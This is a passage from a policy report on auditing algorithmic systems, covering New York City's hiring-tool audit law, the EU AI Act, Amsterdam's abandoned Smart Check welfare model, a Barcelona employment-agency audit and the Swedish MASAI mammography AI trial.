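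Small groups pose a different problem. In the invented table, the tool selected 5 of 15 Native American applicants. Two more selections would have raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.93, so it is weak evidence for or against bias. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves. But if an employer receives few applications from a group every year, the published ratios may never show a real bias against that group.

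Missing answers are a bigger problem than small groups, because many applicants do not state their race or sex and auditors are not allowed to guess. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing answers could change a result. Suppose another 65 applicants in the example did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 54/200, or 27%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 119/200, or 59.5%. With the white rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.54 to 1.19.

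Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such extremes are unlikely. But 83% of the audits they examined lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, applicants without this data far outnumbered those with it. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

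Even a sound impact ratio may be based on other companies' data. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records for a joint audit, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on records from others. Readers often cannot tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

### Most employers publish nothing

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched these companies' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.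 Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have hidden the audit. Of the 26 companies that answered Wright and colleagues' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

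Under the department's definition of "substantially," an employer can easily avoid an audit by changing how much weight it gives a tool's score. Two employers might rent the same tool and combine its score with a work sample and an interview. If one gives the score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, it needs an audit. If the second employer weights all three equally, it does not need one, because the score counts for no more than any other criterion. Applicants cannot see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether it needs an audit.

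Employers also have a reason to withhold unfavorable audits. A ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet nearly all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. This is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

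Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain up to 23 ratios, and a single low one is enough for it to count toward that 53%. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted anything. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

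The published audits also contained mistakes. In 54% of them, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed", although the law doesn't define a passing result, and Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that this auditor had failed.

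The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. This reduces the use of biased software, but nobody knows whether applicants fare better with the human recruiters who replace it, because nobody has to audit the recruiters' decisions. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover every tool that ranks or scores applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, so that employers have less discretion.

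### The city's enforcement

In June 2025, the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that it had received few complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, suggested one explanation for the lack of complaints. His staff examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

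The Comptroller's December 2025 report also covered the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence. The department knew of these companies because researchers had found their audits online, so its review left out the larger number of employers that had published nothing.

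The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of posted audits. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, say the law allows the department to look for such violations. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Until the city resolves this disagreement, an employer that discloses nothing runs little risk.

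The city's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department around the start of 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to enforce more aggressively overall, helped by more money and staff. The duties under Local Law 144 seem unchanged, since the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described them in August just as the 2023 rules do.

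Connecticut has chosen to require disclosure but not audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants when a tool substantially influences a decision, what data it uses and where the data come from. An earlier version of the bill would have made employers give the main reasons for a rejection, as lenders do, but legislators removed that requirement. Courts may consider an employer's own bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test.

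### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who reports bad news to a client may not be hired again. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets a 0. An auditor gets a 3 if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays them and they have an enforceable right of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms get a 2, because the auditor belongs to a separate organisation but is paid by the audited company. New York's rules allow companies to pay their outside auditors in this way.

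The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from an experiment on industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. The plants normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

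For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, were audited under a new system, while the others continued as before. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the selected plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited a random sample of these plants, usually soon after the auditor, and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

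Under the old arrangements, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful only under the new one, so the problem was their incentives rather than a lack of skill.

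The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator, made most of the reductions. Because the assignment, the payment and the re-checks all changed together, the experiment can't show how much central payment would achieve alone.

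### From smokestacks to software

Raji and colleagues compare audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They argue that the word "audit" covers very different institutions, and they distinguish five design features. Gujarat's reformed system and New York's law differ on all five.

| Feature | Gujarat's reformed system | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes an audit | Plants the regulator identifies | Employers that consider themselves covered |
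| Independence | Random assignment, fixed fee from a central fund | Employer or vendor chooses and pays |
| Auditor's access | Takes measurements at the plant | No guaranteed access to the tool |
| Standards | Legal limits and established instruments | A fixed formula, with wide choice of data and no pass mark |
| After the audit | Report goes to a regulator that can punish the plant | Summary goes on the employer's website |

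New York could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly cheaply, for example by charging covered employers a flat fee and choosing their auditors by lot. Re-checks would also work to some extent. Two competent auditors given the same list of applicants should calculate the same impact ratio, so the city could catch and penalise the arithmetic errors that Gerchick and colleagues found.

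The auditor's choices would be harder to re-check. Two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar readings, and if they don't, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. An auditor of hiring software has no comparable instrument. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, New York's rules leave her to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. She might use two years of records where another auditor used one, or pool several employers' data, and honestly get a different ratio. If the re-check gave a different result, the city could not tell whether she had favoured the client or made another reasonable choice. Paying her when the results agreed would then reward her for guessing what the checker would do.

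The auditor in Gujarat also collected her own evidence. A hiring auditor usually depends on records from the employer or the vendor, and a company could leave out an unfavorable month before handing them over. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade the evidence separately from the auditor, and give the audit the lowest of its grades. By that reasoning, central payment would do little for an audit based on records that the company could secretly alter.

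An auditor with no conflict of interest can also measure the wrong thing. The standards agency NIST is a public body and did not need to please the vendors whose facial recognition systems it regularly tested. But Raji and colleagues describe how it did not compare error rates between racial groups until 2019, after outside researchers had published an audit of their own. NIST's later tests showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

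Gujarat's results therefore support paying auditors independently most strongly where a regulator already knows whom to audit and what to measure. New York has a formula but does not know which employers should be using it, and randomly assigning auditors cannot help when an employer never asks for one. The city would probably gain more at first from covering every tool that scores applicants and collecting the audits in one public register. Once employers could no longer avoid an audit by declaring themselves exempt, they would have a stronger motive to shop for a lenient auditor, and who chose and paid the auditor would matter much more.

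## The EU AI Act and a welfare model built for inspection

Under New York's law, a hiring tool is audited only when an employer accepts that it needs an audit. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, instead requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that others can check them, and to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The Act is the broadest law of this kind, but its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

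Amsterdam tried much of this before the Act existed. The city built a human-readable model for screening welfare applications, tested it repeatedly for bias and gave journalists the code. It dropped the model in 2023, after a pilot on real applicants.

### What a provider must build and record

The Act defines high-risk systems through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including biometric identification, education, hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and the courts. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI component that protects safety in one of these products is high-risk if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer".

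Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation that covers its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the test results. The provider must keep this file for ten years. The system must record events automatically throughout its life so that people can trace dangerous situations. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

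The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups, and must design the system so that a person can oversee it, disregard its output or stop it.

National authorities that police the market can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Source code alone would reveal little about a neural network, because what the network has learned is in its weights.

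### Records and instructions, or understanding?

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a model that people can understand. A system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. On a strict reading, deployers can interpret a score only if they know what produced it, while on a looser reading they need to know only what the score means and when to distrust it.

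The rest of the Act favours the looser reading. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and the article on human oversight refers to whatever interpretation tools are available. Verma and colleagues regard explainability as a key principle of the Act but find no specific technique or enforcement mechanism for achieving it.

A provider could therefore probably sell something like the retina network for a high-risk use, even though nobody knows what it detects. But the technical standards that would settle the question are late.

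### Who carries out the assessment

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms. Even then, a provider that fully applies the official standards can assess its system internally. Verma and colleagues therefore overstate the role of notified bodies when they describe them as evaluating high-risk systems in welfare, hiring and education.

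For credit scoring, hiring and welfare, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies. This is not a third-party audit, although an authority may later ask to see the evidence.

How a product is assessed depends on the law covering that product. The 2026 regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus, makes clear that a high-risk AI component does not automatically mean a notified body must assess the product. If the product's law lets a manufacturer follow harmonised standards and assess its own product, the manufacturer can still do so.

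### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. EU legislators said that standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives a vendor a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then leave its design unchanged, perhaps even when fixing a fault would require a redesign. The 2024 Act did set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

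### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an Annex III system to reach a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and other EU law already provides one for many automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision.

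The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the operator had used. The company refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets.

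A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula over about a year, so that CK could check this information. Dana, the invented loan applicant, used roughly the same information to check her lender's arithmetic.

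The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

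A company with an opaque model can follow that last suggestion fairly easily by testing, as in Dana's case, which changes would have reversed the refusal. This requires only black-box access. But when a model has hundreds of inputs, many different changes would usually have reversed the refusal, and the company chooses which to report. It is also unclear how a company could describe the "principles" of a model whose learned representations have no names.

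The Court ruled that a company may not decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Under this ruling, someone independent of the company could check the formula even if CK never saw it.

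This right is narrower than the American one in one respect, because US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit however they reached the decision. The Court had partly reduced that difference in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Outsiders' access and the reliability of logs

The Act gives academics, journalists and civil-society groups no comparable access, so they still depend on a company's goodwill. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms. They want all three groups to have access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They argue that a conformity assessment checks for compliance, whereas independent researchers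 look for harm.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation, but under the Omnibus they must request it through the market authority. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

The Omnibus also affects how outsiders can test for bias. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats ethnic groups differently needs data on ethnicity, which privacy law normally restricts. The European Union now lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, one of which is that no other party may receive or access the data. So an outside auditor would apparently have to design the tests and ask the company to run them.

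Another weakness is that the Act does not expressly require the logs to be tamper-evident. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audit evidence by who could have falsified it unnoticed. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets a 0, and logs that its provider controls get a 1. A 2 requires the provider to commit to each record in a way that an outside witness can confirm, so that later changes can be detected. A 3 requires records made inside protected computing hardware, which also prevents the provider from fabricating them. Ghanem and Al-Bander devised these grades for AI agents, but an investigator would have the same reasons to doubt a credit model's logs. As written, the Act's logging duty seems to permit grade 1 evidence.

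### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that city officials hoped to show they could do better.

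When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model would decide which applications to pass on instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

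The model was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable relative of the boosted trees in the credit example. It keeps the trees for each input separate and merges them into a curve that a person can look at. In its simplest form, it calculates

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each x is one of 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits or the number of addresses on file. Each f is the curve that training produced for that fact, and b is a constant. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

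Suppose b is −0.4 and an applicant's three addresses add 0.5, her earlier benefits add 0.3, her assets subtract 0.1 and everything else cancels out. Then z is 0.3 and her score is 0.57, so the model flags her. Without the 0.5 from her addresses, z would be −0.2 and her score 0.45, and the model would not flag her. Anyone with the curves can do this calculation for any applicant.

The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also avoided facts such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

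### The bias tests before the pilot

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one.

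Such comparisons depend on what the tester divides by. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
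| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but according to the last one, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The figures imply that city staff judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, an adjustment that narrows the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The difference between the groups may not be real, since the staff may have been biased.

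The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. It gave applications worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for applications with nothing to investigate. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap on the last measure grew, and so did a bias against full-time parents that the city had not been looking for.

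The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than they were.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council wrote in March 2022 that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

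### What the pilot found

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August and that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. The city's own entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says the pilot ran from April to July and that an enforcement officer checked the model's flags before any full investigation began. If caseworkers did not screen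 applications in parallel, the claim that the model did no better than they did would rest on results from an earlier period.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Staff had wanted perhaps another year to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

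One likely cause of the extra flags was the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 500, and 350 of those flags (70%) are correct. If only 70 deserve investigation, it flags 328, and 49 of those flags (15%) are correct. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could have solved this problem by raising the threshold of 0.56, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

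### What people learned by reading the model, and by testing it

Because the model was readable, journalists could enter an invented applicant's details and see how each one changed the score. Before it withdrew, the Participation Council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. But the council needed only a list of inputs for that, which a developer can also provide for an opaque model.

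The bias findings came from comparing the model's flags with investigators' conclusions for each group. A curve can show that a third address raises someone's score, but not whether migrants tend to have more addresses or whether investigators find anything wrong when they look into people with more addresses. The city could have run the same tests on a neural network and reweighted its training data in the same way.

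A supporter of interpretable models might reply that the city did not use the main advantage of such models, that people can find a suspicious curve and correct it by hand. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center article describes anyone trying this. Still, four years of work on a readable model did not prevent the reversal, and the city discovered it only when it used the model on new applicants.

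The outside check depended heavily on records and access. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individuals, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran. The city returned totals for eight demographic characteristics, from three datasets, for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust these figures because the city could have falsified them, though they saw no sign that it had. The city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new figures did not match its earlier bias report.

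Public records can mislead even when nobody intends it. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and fairer to almost all groups, which is what the city believed before the pilot.

After dropping the model, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. New York's law also doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

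### Auditing a whole employment service

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit published in August 2026, covered both the staff and the software at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency matches job seekers with vacancies through a commercial platform called TalentClue. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms and filters. TalentClue returns a list of candidates, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. Galdón-Clavell divides this process into seven stages and looks for where bias could enter each one.

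The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force, then calculated impact ratios (the measure New York uses) by salary, contract type and age.

Overall, the agency seemed to treat men and women alike. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies, the shortlists suggested unequal treatment.

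| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The vacancies matched to women also paid an average of €1,147 less a year, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women. Non-binary candidates did far worse than men, with an impact ratio of 0.295, but there were only 285 entries for them.

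The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so it is unclear whether the agency became fairer or merely more selective. Either way, an audit in 2017 would have given a very different impression from one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor fairness continuously as well as commissioning periodic audits. She works for Eticas, which sells audits, so she has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although an EU research project funded this audit.

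The results do not establish discrimination. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records had no gender listed. One person can also appear in many entries, which probably makes the statistical results look more certain than they are.

People aged 55 or over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared among the candidates in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important audit record state which population it covers and what it leaves out, since even an unaltered record can mislead. Such a statement might have explained why older candidates were missing here.

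### Auditability as a condition of purchase

Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the gaps came from the candidates, the analysts or TalentClue. The vendor had not told the agency how the platform matches and ranks people, or whether it had tested for bias. Nobody outside the company knew whether the platform used simple keyword matching or a learned model. That difference could determine whether the AI Act applies, because the Act does not cover all software that filters a database.

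Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends that public agencies make auditability a condition of purchase. Before using a high-risk system, an agency would secure access to enough documentation, operational data and test results for an independent assessment. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It could also impose this condition without waiting for December 2027, and apply it to older products that the Act's grace period would exempt.

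Vendors may all reject a small agency's terms, or charge more to accept them. Galdón-Clavell does not estimate these costs. Agencies would have a better chance of getting vendors to agree if they bought jointly, or if a national rule set the same terms for all of them.

A contract with the vendor would also leave the agency's own part of the process unrecorded. Barcelona Activa's analysts kept no record of the search terms they chose, the filters they applied or their reasons for rejecting a candidate. TalentClue let them filter by sex and age, and nobody can now find out how often they did.

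## Breast-cancer screening: an opaque model tested by trial

Officials in Amsterdam could inspect every curve in their welfare model, but they dropped it after a pilot. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, radiologists found more cancers and did much less reading of mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of a neural network whose workings they could not inspect. The trial is probably the best evidence against a law requiring that people understand how an AI model works. But it tested one version of one program in one region, and some other medical software has done much worse in outside tests than its developer reported.

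### How a network scores a mammogram

The Swedish trial used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network. A digital mammogram is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products.

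Suppose a tiny filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1 in a row. Over three points with brightness 20, 20 and 80, it gives −20 + 0 + 80 = 60. Over three equally bright points, it gives 0. It is easy to see from the weights why this filter responds to places where the image gets brighter from left to right.

Later layers apply their own filters to these results, and the last layer produces a score. The network is trained only to separate images that show cancer from images that do not. Radiologists describe what they see with a short list of signs, such as a mass, a mass with spikes, distorted tissue or specks of calcium, but nothing in training makes the network keep a separate value for each sign. A value deep in the network may rise when a certain texture appears next to a certain edge, a combination that no radiologist has had reason to name.

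Such combinations can be medically useful. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that networks have learned to predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce racial disparities in pain that doctors could not explain.

### The MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a trial that compared this double reading with AI-supported reading at four Swedish sites. The trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her images. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did.

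In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also circle suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the circles only after looking at the images themselves. They were told to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

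In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results, including the last three rows below, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
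| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had a 29% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval: 9% to 51%). Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and the number of women with false positives differed by only seven.

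Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The two trial groups had equal numbers of the least aggressive type of in situ cancer, which is reassuring. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it, so the AI may have increased overdiagnosis.

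The trial's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate. These are cancers that screening does not catch and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, this rate should have risen. The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

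The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI, at 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. Any overdiagnosed cancers among the 338 would inflate that figure.

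None of these results required anyone to know what the network responds to. Random assignment made the two groups alike in everything except how radiologists read their images, so the method of reading probably caused any difference too large to be chance.

The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with a program, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women it placed in the riskiest 1%. The trial is therefore no evidence for letting the program decide by itself.

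### New scanners and new versions

Results could differ elsewhere, because all the images in MASAI came from one model of scanner and Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a program made by Google on stored mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The program found more cancers than the first human reader. But it would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer scanner, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older scanner by the same manufacturer.

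Kelly and colleagues then ran the program at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two services that ran these sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The program still ranked women by risk as accurately as before, but the threshold for flagging them, which the team had based on images from 2016, was wrong for 2023. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could find and correct the fault without understanding the network, but only because they were monitoring how many women it flagged.

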